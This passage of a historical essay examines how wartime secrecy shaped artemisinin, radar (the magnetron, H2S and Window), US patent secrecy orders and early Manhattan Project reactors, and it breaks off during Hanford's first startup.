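Doctors tried giving artemisinin and mefloquine together because artemisinin acts quickly but soon leaves the body, and mefloquine, which acts more slowly, stays longer. Li Guoqiao, who had led many of Project 523's clinical trials, worked with a Roche research foundation in Hong Kong to test combinations of artemisinin, mefloquine and another drug in a randomized trial between 1982 and 1984.

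Suppose a patient has a trillion parasites and artemisinin kills all but one in 10,000 of them every two days. After two days 100 million are left, after four days 10,000, and after six days about one. A patient who stops after three days still has about a million parasites, and they will multiply. Artemisinin alone therefore needs a course of about seven days, which many people don't finish once they feel well. If the patient also takes mefloquine, a slower-acting drug that stays in the blood for weeks, three days of artemisinin are enough, because the mefloquine has only the last million parasites to kill.

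In the early 1990s, Thailand began treating malaria with a combination of mefloquine and artesunate, another artemisinin derivative. Maude and colleagues report very high cure rates, fewer cases of malaria and a halt to the spread of mefloquine resistance. Mefloquine's side effects are also easier to accept in treatment, because patients take it for only a few days.

Mefloquine reached the world market about 15 years before WHO fully backed artemisinin combinations, largely because it had an American license and a multinational manufacturer. Publishing the Chinese results in 1972 would not have given artemisinin either one. But the license did not mean that anyone had thoroughly studied mefloquine in the healthy people who would take most of it. Artemisinins faced much more doubt and therefore went through much larger trials. In a trial published in 2005, patients with severe malaria who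 received artesunate had a death rate 35 percent lower than those who received quinine. Researchers have also looked for the brain damage seen in rats and dogs given artemisinins, but have not found it in people.

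## Radar: when to risk a secret by using it

China developed artemisinin for a war, but secrecy delayed the drug mostly after that war had ended. With radar, Allied leaders had to decide during the fighting whether to use a new device and risk revealing it. If the Germans shot down an aircraft carrying the device, their engineers could copy it or learn to defeat it. But keeping it at home left the crews already flying without its help. British leaders faced this choice over two inventions in 1942 and 1943.

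### Short waves and the cavity magnetron

A radar set sends out a very short burst of radio waves and picks up the echo from any object in its path. Radio waves travel 328 yards in a millionth of a second, so the echo from an aircraft 1,000 yards away returns after about six millionths of a second, and the delay gives the distance. The operator finds the direction by turning the antenna until the echo is strongest. *Radar*, a US government booklet by the Joint Board on Scientific Information Policy, explains that a shorter wavelength gives a narrower beam from the same antenna, and that a narrower beam can separate objects close together.

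At the start of the war, the shortest practical wavelength was about 1.5 meters. At that wavelength, a beam as narrow as a one-meter dish gives at 10 centimeters would require an antenna 15 meters across, which no bomber could carry. US Army engineers had experimented with waves of a few centimeters in the 1930s, but they got echoes only from nearby objects because they had no powerful source.

John Randall and Henry Boot, physicists at the University of Birmingham, built that source in the winter of 1939–40. In their cavity magnetron, a magnet bends a stream of electrons into a circle inside a copper block. The electrons sweep past slots that open into hollow cavities and set up electrical oscillations there, much as blowing across the mouth of a bottle makes the air inside vibrate. The dimensions of the cavities determine the wavelength. The first model, sealed with wax and connected to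 a vacuum pump, produced 400 watts at 10 centimeters on February 21, 1940, according to the University of Edinburgh (2024). Engineers at Britain's General Electric Company then turned it into a sealed tube that an aircraft could carry.

Inventors in the Soviet Union and Germany also had the idea. Burman (2012) reports that two Soviet engineers built similar magnetrons in Leningrad in 1936 and 1937, obtaining 300 watts at 9 centimeters, and that a Russian journal published their results in April 1940. A German inventor applied for a patent on magnetrons with four and eight cavities in 1938. Britain's advantage was a version that factories could produce and aircrews could use.

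### Giving the magnetron to the Americans

In the autumn of 1940 Sir Henry Tizard, a chemist who advised the British government on air defense, led a mission to the United States with a trunk of technical secrets, including the magnetron. Brittain (1985), in *The magnetron and the beginnings of the microwave age*, reports that the British hesitated to disclose its design because they feared it would reach German intelligence. Every additional engineer who knew the design could leak it. But Britain was short of engineers and factories, and the United States had plenty of both, beyond the range of German bombers.

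The mission brought a working tube as well as drawings. This mattered because the two differed, and Bell Laboratories copied the tube. When its engineers X-rayed the tube on October 7, they found eight cavities, although the drawings showed six. According to *The development of E1189 magnetron*, the discovery caused astonishment and some suspicion.

The NDRC, OSRD's forerunner, set up the Radiation Laboratory at MIT to develop microwave radar. Its founders chose the name as a cover because it suggested nuclear physics, which then seemed to have little military use. The laboratory began with about 20 people late in 1940 and peaked at over 4,000, according to Gross and Sampat, though other counts are slightly lower. British, American and Canadian factories had made well over a million magnetrons by the end of the war, according to Imperial War Museums.

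### Scientists in the test aircraft

British bombers needed microwave radar because their crews could seldom find a target at night. The Butt Report, a 1941 analysis of bombing photographs, had shown that most bombs fell more than five miles from the target (Cavendish Laboratory, *The loss of key scientists during the World Wars*, 2024). The Telecommunications Research Establishment (TRE), Britain's main radar laboratory, designed a radar set called H2S to help crews find their targets. Its scanner rotated under the bomber and sent microwaves toward the ground. Towns returned strong echoes and calm water almost none, so built-up areas and coastlines showed up on a screen in the aircraft.

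Bernard Lovell, the physicist who led the work on H2S, describes its early flights in Web of Stories' *Testing the radar system in the Halifax*, an interview he gave in 2007. When he arrived for the first flight in April 1942, the Deputy Chief of the Air Staff was waiting to come along. The power supply failed and they had to land. The experiments that persuaded officials to back H2S had been done at 10,000 feet, but the Halifax bomber flew at 20,000, where the equipment kept breaking down and the echoes faded. Lovell thought pressure from senior officers had hindered sensible development. But he and his colleagues flew with the equipment, so they saw its faults themselves and could start work on them as soon as they landed. By early June the set could show towns 25 to 30 miles away, up from four or five in April.

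The government had ordered 200 H2S sets from the electronics company EMI while the prototype was still crude. This telescoping differed sharply from how the US Navy had bought radar in peacetime. The Navy installed a set on the battleship *New York* in December 1938, tested it during maneuvers early in 1939 and ordered six copies that October. Peacetime field tests could also reveal new uses. During an Army trial in November 1938, the wind blew a bomber serving as a radar target out to sea, and the operators used the radar to guide it home.

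*Technological Innovation During Protracted War* (2015), a study for the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment, attributes much of the Allied lead in radar to this close contact between scientists and military users. German researchers often lacked test facilities or considered such work beneath them. OSRD later set up an Office of Field Service, which sent scientists to combat areas to study problems and help train the people using its devices.

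The scientists and technicians who tested radar worked near powerful transmitters, and nobody had established a safe level of exposure to microwaves. The known danger was heating. US military doctors examined small groups of radar workers during the war and found no injuries, but these studies could not rule out rare injuries or ones that developed slowly. In 1948 researchers reported that intense microwaves could cloud the lenses of animals' eyes. During the 1950s, after people had worked with microwave radar for more than ten years, the US military adopted a limit of 10 milliwatts per square centimeter, about a tenth of the intensity of strong sunlight.

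### The loss of Halifax V9977

On June 7, 1942, EMI's engineers asked to see H2S working. Lovell had flown with it the night before and got good results, so his colleague Geoffrey Hensby took them up. The Halifax caught fire and crashed in the Wye Valley, near the Welsh border, killing all 11 people aboard. The dead included Hensby and three EMI engineers, among them Alan Blumlein, the inventor of stereophonic sound.

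The Royal Air Force (RAF) traced the fire to a nut in the starboard outer engine. A mechanic had not tightened it properly during an inspection about three hours before the crash. The nut worked loose in flight and a valve failed, which let fuel escape and ignite. The fire spread to the fuel tanks and burned through the wing. The pilot was trying to land when the outer part of the wing broke off.

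Some details of the crash may point to hurried preparation. The pilot had only 13 hours' experience on the Halifax, according to Aviation Safety Network's *ASN Wikibase Occurrence # 74458*, which the site's users wrote. The entry also suggests that the passengers had no parachutes, and it describes early Halifaxes as badly designed for an engine fire, with fuel valves on the wrong side of the fireproof bulkhead and fuel controls that were hard to reach. But none of this shows that anyone rushed the mechanic, who could have made the same mistake in peacetime. Rolls-Royce had ordered the adjustment he was making because valves on this engine tended to work loose, so the work itself was a safety measure.

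The program's haste more clearly affected what was lost in the crash. EMI was preparing to manufacture the H2S set while it was still being developed, so its engineers had good reason to fly with the prototype. The crash killed several of the people who understood H2S best and, as Lovell recalls, destroyed his group's only equipment.

Secrecy affected what people learned about the fire, though it did not cause it. The investigators finished their report on July 1, and officials sent it only to people on a restricted list, according to the Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Archives. They did not announce Blumlein's death for three years. His widow and the head of research at EMI came to suspect sabotage. For many years the only available record was an index card with a different account, in which the crew tried to restart a failed engine and the fire extinguishers did not work. Radar engineers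 at Malvern reinvestigated the crash in the 1980s, but *The loss of Halifax V9977*, a chapter in a biography of Blumlein, notes that they wrote their report for internal use. It is unclear whether secrecy put later crews at risk, because the restricted list may have included the people who maintained other Halifaxes.

### The magnetron over Germany

Officials had at first forbidden the use of the magnetron in H2S on bombing raids. They told EMI to build the sets around the klystron, a weaker microwave tube that a crew could destroy before the Germans reached it. The magnetron was a solid copper block, and no one had found a reliable way to destroy it. Lovell recalls in Web of Stories' *Continued testing with the Halifax and tragedy strikes* that when he searched the burned wreckage of the Halifax, the magnetron was the only thing he recognized.

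American scientists objected strongly when they learned in the autumn of 1942 that Britain now planned to fly the magnetron over Germany. Lovell recounts in *The situation with the Americans and the cavity magnetron* that a delegation including the physicist Isidor Rabi accused the British of risking the war. The Americans had also tested H2S and failed to make it work, so they saw little benefit in the risk. The British government released the magnetron while the Soviet army was winning at Stalingrad. H2S guided its first raid, on Hamburg, at the end of January 1943.

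The Germans had a set within days, after a Stirling bomber carrying H2S crashed near Rotterdam on the night of February 2. Bauer (2009), in *The German Wartime Struggle to catch up with Allied Power Magnetron Technology*, reports that within two weeks Germany had formed a committee with far-reaching powers to study the set. The committee first met on February 22. That month an engineer at the electronics company Telefunken wrote a full description of the set and noted that the magnetron appeared to be a copy of a Russian patent.

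The Germans were much slower to produce a rival radar. In *A secret report by Hackenberg on the cavity magnetron*, Lovell says the same engineer told him in the 1970s that Hitler had ordered them to disregard the magnetron and continue with existing equipment. This account is hard to reconcile with the committee's powers, and Lovell was recalling the conversation about thirty years later. Still, only a few German night fighters had centimeter-wave radar by the end of the war. Turning a laboratory magnetron into a reliable airborne tube took factories, skilled people and time, and Germany was short of all three by 1943.

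Britain might have made the same mistake. In 1940, as the Germans approached Paris, TRE's director received orders to put all his staff on existing radar. His deputy persuaded him to let a small group continue its microwave research.

The capture did more harm by revealing to German engineers which wavelength to listen for. By early 1944 some German night fighters carried Naxos, a receiver that picked up H2S transmissions and could lead them to the bombers. Crews could reduce this danger by switching H2S on only when they needed it, but they could not use it without transmitting. Once the Germans knew the wavelength, destroying the magnetron in every crashed bomber would not have stopped them from detecting those transmissions.

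In *My paper on the story of the magnetron*, Lovell estimates that the belief in secrecy delayed centimeter-wave radar by six months. He thinks this mattered little to Bomber Command, which had other navigation aids, but a great deal to the aircraft that hunted submarines. German submarines carried receivers that warned them of the older 1.5-meter radar but could not detect the new wavelength. Lovell calculates that using it six months earlier would have saved nearly a million tons of merchant shipping.

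He calls this "just calculation," and it assumes that enough sets would have been ready and the Germans would have been as slow to respond six months earlier. The argument for secrecy was also weaker at sea, because an aircraft shot down over the Atlantic usually took its magnetron to the bottom. A ban on flights over Germany need not have delayed the magnetron's use over the ocean.

### Window

Window was much simpler than the magnetron. A crew dropped bundles of metal-coated paper strips, and each bundle produced an echo like an aircraft's. A strip reflects best when it is about half as long as the radar's wavelength, so 27-centimeter strips worked best against Würzburg, a German gun-control radar with a wavelength of about 54 centimeters. Soon the screens showed so many false echoes that the operators could not pick out the bombers.

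*The Strategic Air Offensive Against Germany 1939-1945* (Webster and Frankland, 1961), Britain's official history, follows the decision meeting by meeting. The Chiefs of Staff approved Window in April 1942. They withdrew their approval after Lord Cherwell, Churchill's scientific adviser, pointed out that it would also affect airborne radar, so British night fighters might lose German bombers if the Germans copied it.

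Secrecy soon stopped being a good reason to wait. RAF crews were already gossiping about Window, and a cartoon based on it had appeared in the *Daily Mirror*. Officials tried spreading a rumor that the trials had failed. In October 1942 British intelligence correctly reported that the Germans certainly understood the principle. *Düppel considerations*, from the Centre for German Communication and related Technology, lists German work on the same idea, code-named Düppel, from 1941 or 1942. The RAF Museum's *Bundle of Window* notes that the Germans had not used it because they feared the British would copy it.

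Both sides therefore had the same weapon, Window, and each held it back for fear of the other's response. By 1943 this restraint helped Germany far more than Britain. Between April 1 and July 14, Britain lost 858 bombers and Germany lost 27. If Window had prevented a third of these losses on each side, Britain would have kept 286 more bombers and Germany nine. In late 1940, when German bombers were attacking British cities almost every night, Window would have helped Germany more. A count of bombers leaves out the damage that the surviving German crews might do, which was the main worry of Herbert Morrison, the minister responsible for civil defense. But in June 1943 the Air Ministry thought Germany could send at most 75 to 100 long-range bombers against Britain in one night.

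Commanders were slow to recognize the change. At a conference in November 1942, the head of Fighter Command argued for withholding Window, and the deputy who represented Bomber Command did not press for its use. Participants at a conference in April 1943 recommended starting on May 1, although they learned that factories had not made enough Window and had cut it to the wrong size. The Chiefs of Staff then postponed its use again, until after the invasion of Sicily. On July 15, with the landings under way, Morrison still objected, and Churchill took personal responsibility for approving Window.

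Bomber Command first used Window on the night of July 24, when it sent 791 aircraft to Hamburg and lost 12. German controllers gave confused orders, and searchlights swept the sky aimlessly. The table compares losses before and after.

| Major raids in 1943 | Aircraft sent | Missing | Returned damaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battle of the Ruhr, March to July, without Window | 18,506 | 4.7% | 11.5% |
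| Four Hamburg raids, July 24 to August 2 | 3,095 | 2.8% | 5.6% |
| All raids on Germany, July 24 to November 18 | 17,021 | 4.1% | 6.6% |

The advantage shrank quickly. The share of bombers missing rose from 1.5 percent in the first Hamburg raid to 2.2, 3.5 and 4 percent in the next three. By the second raid, German controllers had stopped trying to direct each fighter to one bomber and were broadcasting the position of the whole stream so that pilots could search for targets by eye. Not all of the increase was due to this change, since losses usually rose when bombers returned to the same city, and bombers on the last raid flew through violent storms.

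The Chiefs of Staff told the July meeting that Window would have saved 286 bombers if crews had used it from April 1. Sir Charles Portal, the head of the RAF, put the number at 230. The estimates differed because they started from different counts of losses. Each was about a third of its count, and that fraction was a forecast. If Window had reduced losses only by the difference between the first and last rows of the table, about 13 percent, it would have saved 110 bombers. That figure is probably too low, because Webster and Frankland believe that losses would have kept rising without Window. Most of these aircraft carried seven men, so 110 to 286 bombers would have carried roughly 800 to 2,000 airmen.

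Window's supporters could exaggerate too. An Air Ministry report claimed that Window had saved 78 aircraft on the first night, based on the average loss of 6.1 percent in earlier heavy raids on Hamburg. At that rate, Bomber Command would have lost about 48 aircraft instead of 12, a saving of about 36.

These estimates leave out the first year of the delay. They also assume that Window was available on April 1, although much of it was the wrong size then. Factories might have corrected that sooner if commanders had planned to use Window. But the lower losses with Window also allowed Bomber Command to attack Hamburg four times in ten days. The raids killed more than 30,000 people, most of them in a firestorm on the night of July 27.

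The Germans never used Window effectively, and they had failed to prepare for it even though a German test station had proposed a countermeasure in January 1943. The countermeasure used the Doppler effect, the change in frequency of an echo from a moving object, to distinguish aircraft from drifting foil. Engineers demonstrated it on August 10, seventeen days after the first Hamburg raid. German officials had severely restricted any mention of Düppel, their name for Window, which may have slowed work on defenses against it.

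### Radar after the war

In 1945 the US government sold the *Radar* booklet to the public for 15 cents. The Radiation Laboratory closed at the end of that year, but the government paid some of the laboratory's staff to stay and write down what they had learned. The resulting 28 volumes, published between 1947 and 1953, cover antennas, magnetrons, receivers and much else. Engineers in many countries used them as standard textbooks. Some inventions remained under secrecy orders, but a company that wanted to build microwave equipment no longer had to rediscover the basic methods. Makers of penicillin outside the wartime program often had to.

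Navigation was an obvious civilian use. Merchant ships installed radar to avoid collisions in fog. Ships and aircraft also used Loran, a Radiation Laboratory system that let navigators find their position by comparing the arrival times of signals from radio stations on land. The laboratory also invented a system that let a controller on the ground follow an aircraft by radar and talk the pilot down through cloud. Air forces relied on it during the Berlin airlift of 1948–49.

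Radar came to civilian air traffic control more slowly, and money was a greater obstacle than secrecy. Much of the airspace over the United States still had no radar coverage in 1956, when two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon, killing 128 people. Congress then paid for a much larger network.

Radar also helped create the semiconductor industry. Ordinary vacuum tubes worked poorly as detectors in microwave receivers, so engineers went back to small crystals of silicon or germanium. The crystals' performance depended on their purity, and wartime contracts paid laboratories and companies to learn how to purify and test them. When Bell Laboratories made the first transistor in 1947, it used a type of germanium that Purdue University had developed for radar. The microwave oven came directly from the magnetron, after an engineer at Raytheon, a major magnetron manufacturer, noticed that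 microwaves could heat food.

*America, Jump-started* (Gross and Sampat, 2020) used data on all the inventions that OSRD funded, many of them in electronics and communications. It found that the funding helped create local clusters of technology companies that lasted until at least the 1970s. A cluster with twice the rate of OSRD funding in the 1940s had about 30 percent more patents by 1970, according to a summary by ITIF, a Washington think tank (*R&D Spending During WWII Spurred Wave of Innovation Lasted Through 1970s*, 2023).

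OSRD chose places that already had strong universities and companies, so some of those clusters might have grown anyway. Continued military spending could also explain part of the growth, but Gross and Sampat found in preliminary work that the effect did not depend on how many local patents the government funded after the war. They think it more likely that companies and skilled workers attracted others to the same places. Their results cover all of OSRD's research and don't separate radar's share of the growth.

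## Wartime patent secrecy and what it cost

OSRD could restrict what its own contractors disclosed, but many useful inventions came from people and companies that had never worked for it. The government restricted their disclosures through the Patent Office. From July 1940, any patent applicant could receive a secrecy order, which forbade the applicant to disclose the invention and held up the patent until the government lifted the order.

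Under an ordinary patent, inventors publish how an invention works and in return can stop others from copying it for a number of years. A secrecy order prevented both publication and protection. In *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, Gross (2022) used the archives of three wartime agencies to reconstruct how officials issued these orders and to estimate the harm they caused.

### Easy to impose, hard to lift

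On July 1, 1940, Congress revived a power from the end of the First World War, allowing the Commissioner of Patents to order secrecy whenever disclosure might be "detrimental to the public safety or defense." At first, applicants who disobeyed lost only their patent rights. In 1941 Congress added penalties of up to two years in prison and a $10,000 fine. It also barred people from applying for a foreign patent on any American invention without permission, even if the invention was not under a secrecy order. The 1940 law was due to expire after two years, but in 1942 Congress extended it for the rest of the war.

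The Patent Office had 65 examining divisions, each covering one subject. If the head of a division thought an application was relevant to national defense, he sent it to a special office for review by the Army and Navy's patent board, the War Production Board, OSRD and the Petroleum Administration for War. A recommendation from any one of these agencies was enough for a secrecy order. One reviewer at the War Production Board said he asked whether the invention had a direct bearing on the war effort and whether the information could help the enemy.

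The applicant then received a standard letter and had no right of appeal. The letter suggested offering the invention to the government. An applicant who did so could later sue for compensation if the government used the invention, but only after receiving a patent. Applicants could also ask permission to share an invention with trustworthy people whose help they needed to develop or manufacture it.

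By June 14, 1945, the Patent Office had issued 11,182 secrecy orders. About one in 25 patent applications filed during the war received an order, but the share was much higher in some fields. Among applications from 1939 to 1945 that eventually became patents, orders covered 45 percent in cryptography, 38 percent in radar and 29 percent in synthetic resins and rubber. In each of these fields, the share passed 60 percent in the peak year.

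Lifting an order was much harder than imposing one, because all four agencies had to agree. If each agency had independently been 80 percent likely to agree, all four would have agreed only 41 percent of the time. In practice reviewers often deferred to each other, but the process still took two to six months. Paul Stoutenburgh, who wrote to Bush about the problem in April 1945, said the "natural tendency" was to "play it safe" and leave an order in force. OSRD's surviving records identify 4,837 orders but note only 311 that officials lifted individually.

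The orders also caused trouble abroad. National Cash Register risked losing its British patent rights because its American order forbade it to go ahead with an application. Bush reported that OSRD's contractors feared foreign companies would reach world markets before them.

### Lifting nearly all the orders at once

On August 30, 1945, a new Patent Commissioner, Casper Ooms, called the agencies together to discuss lifting the secrecy orders faster. The War Department wanted to keep some inventions secret, so the agencies were given 90 days to list exceptions. The same day, Ooms issued a general order that would lift all other secrecy orders on November 30.

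This meant that an invention was released unless an agency asked to keep it secret, whereas before it had stayed secret unless someone asked four agencies to release it. By the end of the year fewer than 800 orders remained, most of them on nuclear inventions, which Bush had made sure would stay secret. The War Production Board had already shown that a systematic review could work. In 1944 it re-examined the 1,700 applications for which it had recommended secrecy, and by September 1945 nearly all of them had been released.

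The 1940 law stayed in force until 1952. Friedman, an Army cryptologist, received an order under that law and then offered his invention to the Secretary of War, nearly three years after he had applied for the patent (Friedman, 1947).

### Which companies stopped patenting

Gross identified 8,475 of the roughly 11,200 applications under secrecy orders, and 6,353 of these had become patents by 1979. He also found about 19,000 applications that reviewers had considered and cleared. These are a better comparison for the secret applications than ordinary patents are, because an examiner had thought them sensitive enough to refer for review.

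He first tested whether companies left the fields in which they had received secrecy orders. For companies that had held patents before the war and received at least one order, he measured the share of each company's wartime applications in a field that was secret. He then checked whether the company filed any patent in that field after the war. Companies with more than three-quarters of their applications in a field under orders became 27 percentage points less likely to file there in 1946–50 than companies with a quarter or less. The gap was still 24 points in 1956–60. Among companies without an OSRD contract, it was larger, at 36 points in 1946–50, while companies with contracts showed no clear change.

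This measure may exaggerate the effect. A company whose only wartime application in a field was made secret falls into the most affected group, while a company with one of four made secret falls into the least affected. The most affected group therefore probably includes many companies that were never very active in the field and might have left it anyway.

The results for specialized companies are even harder to interpret. Gross found that, among companies that had patented in only one field before the war, those with more than a quarter of their applications under secrecy orders became 79 percentage points less likely to file any patent in 1946–50 than those with a tenth or less. But 62 points of that gap had already opened by 1935–39, before the government issued any orders.

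Even where the orders did drive companies away, patent records cannot show whether they stopped inventing or kept their inventions as trade secrets. Officials at the August 1945 meeting had worried that peacetime orders would lead to this kind of secrecy. Gross thinks companies more likely cut research, because small companies reacted most and earlier work suggests that large ones switch more readily to trade secrets. He suggests the effect lasted because a company that has moved its staff and equipment to another field cannot cheaply move them back.

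### Fewer inventions built on the secret ones

Gross next asked whether secrecy kept other inventors from building on an invention. He used citations, which are a later patent's references to similar earlier ones. Patent examiners added most of them in this period, so a citation shows that two inventions were closely related, but not that the later inventor had read the earlier patent.

Reviewers chose important inventions to keep secret, and secret patents eventually received more than one and a half times as many citations as typical patents from the same field and year. Comparing the citations of secret and ordinary patents would therefore be a misleading test of whether secrecy did harm. Gross instead used the mass release in 1945, when an invention from 1940 might have been secret for five years and one from that spring for a few months. If secrecy did harm, the older secret patents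 should have done worse than the newer ones, relative to other patents of their own year.

The table shows this comparison for applicants without OSRD contracts. The last column gives the average extra wait for a patent, for all applicants.

| Year of application | Secret patents' chance of ever being cited, compared with patents that reviewers had cleared (percentage points) | Extra years before the patent was granted |
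|---|---|---|
| 1940 | −6.5 | 2.5 |
| 1941 | −3.9 | 2.3 |
| 1942 | −1.7 | 1.3 |
| 1943 | +2.1 | 0.8 |
| 1944 | +0.4 | 0.4 |
| 1945 | +6.4 | 0.2 |

The 1945 inventions, which spent little time in secrecy, were more likely to be cited, as one would expect of important inventions, but the 1940 inventions had lost that advantage. The difference between the two years is 12.9 percentage points, or about 15 percent of the average patent's 86 percent chance of being cited. The estimates for single years are imprecise, and only 1943 and 1945 differ clearly from 1940.

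Reviewers probably did not become stricter as the war went on, so the 1945 secrets were unlikely to have been better inventions to begin with. Reviewers ordered secrecy for about 25 percent of the applications they considered in 1941 and 40 percent in 1945, which suggests that their standards, if they changed at all, became looser. The pattern also appears only in citations by other patent owners and not in companies' citations of their own patents, as expected if secrecy caused it, because companies always knew about their own secret inventions.

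Most of the lost citations would have come soon after the invention. Secret patents from 1945 were 23 percentage points more likely than those from 1940 to be cited by patents filed three years later, again measured against cleared patents of the same year. After ten years there was no clear difference. Inventors eventually used the old ideas, but some inventions that would have followed in the first few years never appeared.

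The Patent Office began printing references on patents only in February 1947, so the citation record misses the earliest follow-on patents. Gross therefore also tracked words that first appeared in patent titles during the war. Among applicants without OSRD contracts, new words from secret 1940 patents appeared in about 37 percent as many later titles as new words from cleared 1940 patents. New words from secret 1944 patents appeared in about 2.4 times as many later titles as those from cleared 1944 patents. This supports the citation results, although fewer than 100 of the new words in his full collection came from secret patents.

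Gross found no loss of citations for OSRD's contractors, which owned 60 to 80 percent of the secret patents. They could sometimes get permission to share inventions with other military suppliers, so engineers who needed the information may still have received it. The harm he measured fell on the remaining 20 to 40 percent, which belonged to companies and individuals outside the government's research network.

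His results also exclude the Manhattan Project's patents, because they stayed secret after 1945 and took ten to twelve years on average to be granted. He could not tell how much the secrecy orders slowed whole fields. Patenting in the most affected fields grew faster than elsewhere before, during and after the war, with a dip in 1946–48 that may just reflect the end of military research. It might have grown faster still without secrecy, but the war changed too much else for anyone to measure that.

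### Secret chemicals in DuPont's catalogs

Gross searched the catalogs of DuPont, the largest American chemical manufacturer, to find out whether secrecy also kept products off the market. He looked for 572 chemical terms that had first appeared in patent titles during the war, 45 of them in secret patents.

| Catalog edition | Terms from secret patents (out of 45) | Terms from other patents (out of 527) |
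|---|---|---|
| 1938 | 2 | 40 |
| 1944 | 0 | 50 |
| 1946 | 1 | 59 |
| 1949 | 3 | 61 |
| 1955–56 | 6 | 81 |

If secret terms had appeared as often as the others, the 1944 catalog would have contained about four of them and the 1946 catalog about five. By the mid-1950s the difference had almost disappeared. Some of these chemicals may have been missing because the armed forces were taking the whole supply, which would have kept them out of a commercial catalog even without a secrecy order.

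The missing terms also came mainly from other companies' patents. DuPont may have licensed and sold fewer of these companies' products because the inventors could not tell DuPont about them. Only 13 of the secret terms came from DuPont's own patents, too few to show whether the company held back its own inventions. The catalogs are therefore weaker evidence than the citations, but they are consistent with a delay of several years.

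### Keeping words out of print

The orders seem to have kept technical language out of public view. Gross tracked new words from wartime patent titles in the text of other patents and in books Google has scanned. Until 1945, words from secret patents became no more common in either source than words from other patents. They then became much more common and stayed so. In the scanned books, words from patents that reviewers had cleared showed no such increase.

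The orders were only one reason for this silence. Military classification and other wartime controls covered many of the same subjects and were relaxed at about the same time. Publishers also had new reasons to print books about radar after the war.

A word's absence from books does not show that the enemy did not know about the invention. Gross gives "penicillin" as an example of a word from a secret patent, but the drug was already famous by 1943. No patent order could have kept the cavity magnetron from the Germans once a bomber carrying it had crashed. Gross's evidence shows that the orders limited what people could read, but not how many secrets Germany or Japan would otherwise have learned or what they could have done with them.

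### Secrecy orders since the war

Congress made the system permanent with the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951. The Act kept the wartime penalties but gave applicants a right of appeal and made peacetime orders expire after a year unless the requesting agency renews them. A single interested agency can still force an order, because the Commissioner must issue one whenever that agency's head decides that publication would harm national security (Federal Register, 2025).

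Secrecy orders range from export limits, which still let a company disclose the invention for ordinary business at home, to full classification. They can cover an invention that a private person developed and owns without government help, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy*. Compensation can be small. Two inventors, Budimir and Desanka Damnjanovic, sued the Air Force over a secrecy order in 2014 and settled the next year for $63,000.

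Secrecy orders are much rarer than they were during the war. Between 2005 and 2015 the Patent Office issued 1,171 on 5.8 million applications, about one in 5,000. In 2012 it asked for comments on extending them to inventions that mattered to the economy but not to defense. Business and legal groups objected that this would discourage research or drive it out of the American patent system.

Agencies renew most secrecy orders each year, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *invention secrecy 2017*, so the yearly renewals have not freed inventions on the scale of the mass release in 1945. Patent Office figures in the federation's *Invention Secrecy Activity* show that the government issued 674 new orders in fiscal years 2020 to 2024 and lifted only 81. More than half of the new orders, 356, came in 2024, up from 125 the year before. At the end of that fiscal year, 6,471 orders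 were in force. *Your patent sucks*, a video about the system, gives a later total of 6,543 and reports that 18 of the new orders in fiscal 2025 went to private inventors.

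## The Manhattan Project's plants and laboratories: design margins and accidents

Outside inventors lost time and money because of patent secrecy. Inside the Manhattan Project, secrecy also put lives at risk, because some workers handled enriched uranium without knowing that it could start a chain reaction. Yet the project's engineers built generous margins into some designs, and at one reactor a margin probably saved far more time than it took to add.

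In a chain reaction, a neutron splits an atomic nucleus, which releases two or three more neutrons. If on average one of these splits another nucleus, the reaction sustains itself, a state called criticality. Physicists write this average as *k*. The reaction dies out if *k* is below 1 and grows if it is above 1. Water, metal and impurities all absorb neutrons and lower *k*, so the designers of early reactors had little margin above 1. The first reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team ran in Chicago in December 1942, reached a *k* of only 1.006, as Rhodes (2006) recounts in *Hanford and History*.

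### Full-size plants before pilot results

The Army dropped two of Conant's five methods and built full plants for the other three. Two plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, separated uranium-235, the fissile form, from ordinary uranium. One used magnets, and the other used gaseous diffusion, pumping uranium gas through porous barriers. The third method used reactors at Hanford, Washington, to turn ordinary uranium into plutonium.

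In October 1942 the Chicago physicists were still debating how to cool a large reactor. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, gave them a week to decide and argued that even a wrong decision was better than none, according to OSTI's *Reactor Design*, a US government history.

The chemical company DuPont, which designed and operated Hanford, first built a pilot reactor at Oak Ridge. The pilot started up on November 4, 1943, but workers had already begun building the first full-size reactor in October, according to Hanford Site's *B Reactor*. The pilot also used air for cooling, while the Hanford reactors would use river water. Dale Babcock, a DuPont chemist, told an interviewer for Manhattan Project Voices that the pilot would have been a reasonable test of an earlier, gas-cooled design, but that the change to water made the problems very different.

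The fuel was nearly late too. Hanford's uranium came in short rods called slugs, each sealed in an aluminum can to keep water out. The Manhattan District (1946) reports in its official history of Hanford's operations that engineers spent the year to mid-1944 looking for a canning method that worked. They did not have enough slugs for the first reactor until mid-September, days before it started. Despite the delay, they still tested every slug instead of a sample, because a leak could have fouled a running reactor. They exposed the slugs to high-pressure steam, which would get in through any pinhole.

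Paying for several methods was expensive. Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, estimates that separating uranium took about 60 percent of the budget. The uranium route cost about three times as much as the plutonium route and produced fewer bombs, but pursuing both was insurance because they could fail for different reasons. Uranium-235 was hard to obtain but could be used in a simple bomb, while plutonium was cheaper to make but needed a much more difficult bomb design.

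The separation methods also worked better together. Late in the war, engineers realized that each was most efficient at a different stage of enrichment, and they began feeding the product of one plant into the next. But having several methods may have made it too easy to give up on one. The project abandoned the centrifuge, which small teams got working after the war with fairly minor changes and which became about 50 times as efficient as the other methods. Ord thinks the wartime engineers had committed too early to one basic design.

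### The spare channels at Hanford

The Chicago physicists, led by Eugene Wigner, designed the Hanford reactor as a graphite block with about 1,500 horizontal channels for the slugs, arranged in a cylinder. DuPont had the block's unused corners drilled too, raising the total by a third to 2,004. Some scientists complained of the company's "excessive caution," according to *The Manhattan Project*, an online history. They feared that Germany was ahead, and the change did delay the work. In the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Dale Babcock's Interview (1986)*, Babcock recalls that the blocks for the reactor's shield were about to leave the factory when DuPont asked for more holes. He calls the lost time "acceptable" but does not give a figure.

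Operators started the reactor late on September 26, 1944, with uranium in 901 channels, and raised it to 9 megawatts the next morning. Within hours the reaction began to weaken. They withdrew the control rods, which absorb neutrons, but by evening they could no longer keep the reaction going. They suspected a water leak but found none. At about one o'clock on the morning of September 28, the reactor began to recover without repair. When they raised the power again, it weakened in the same way.

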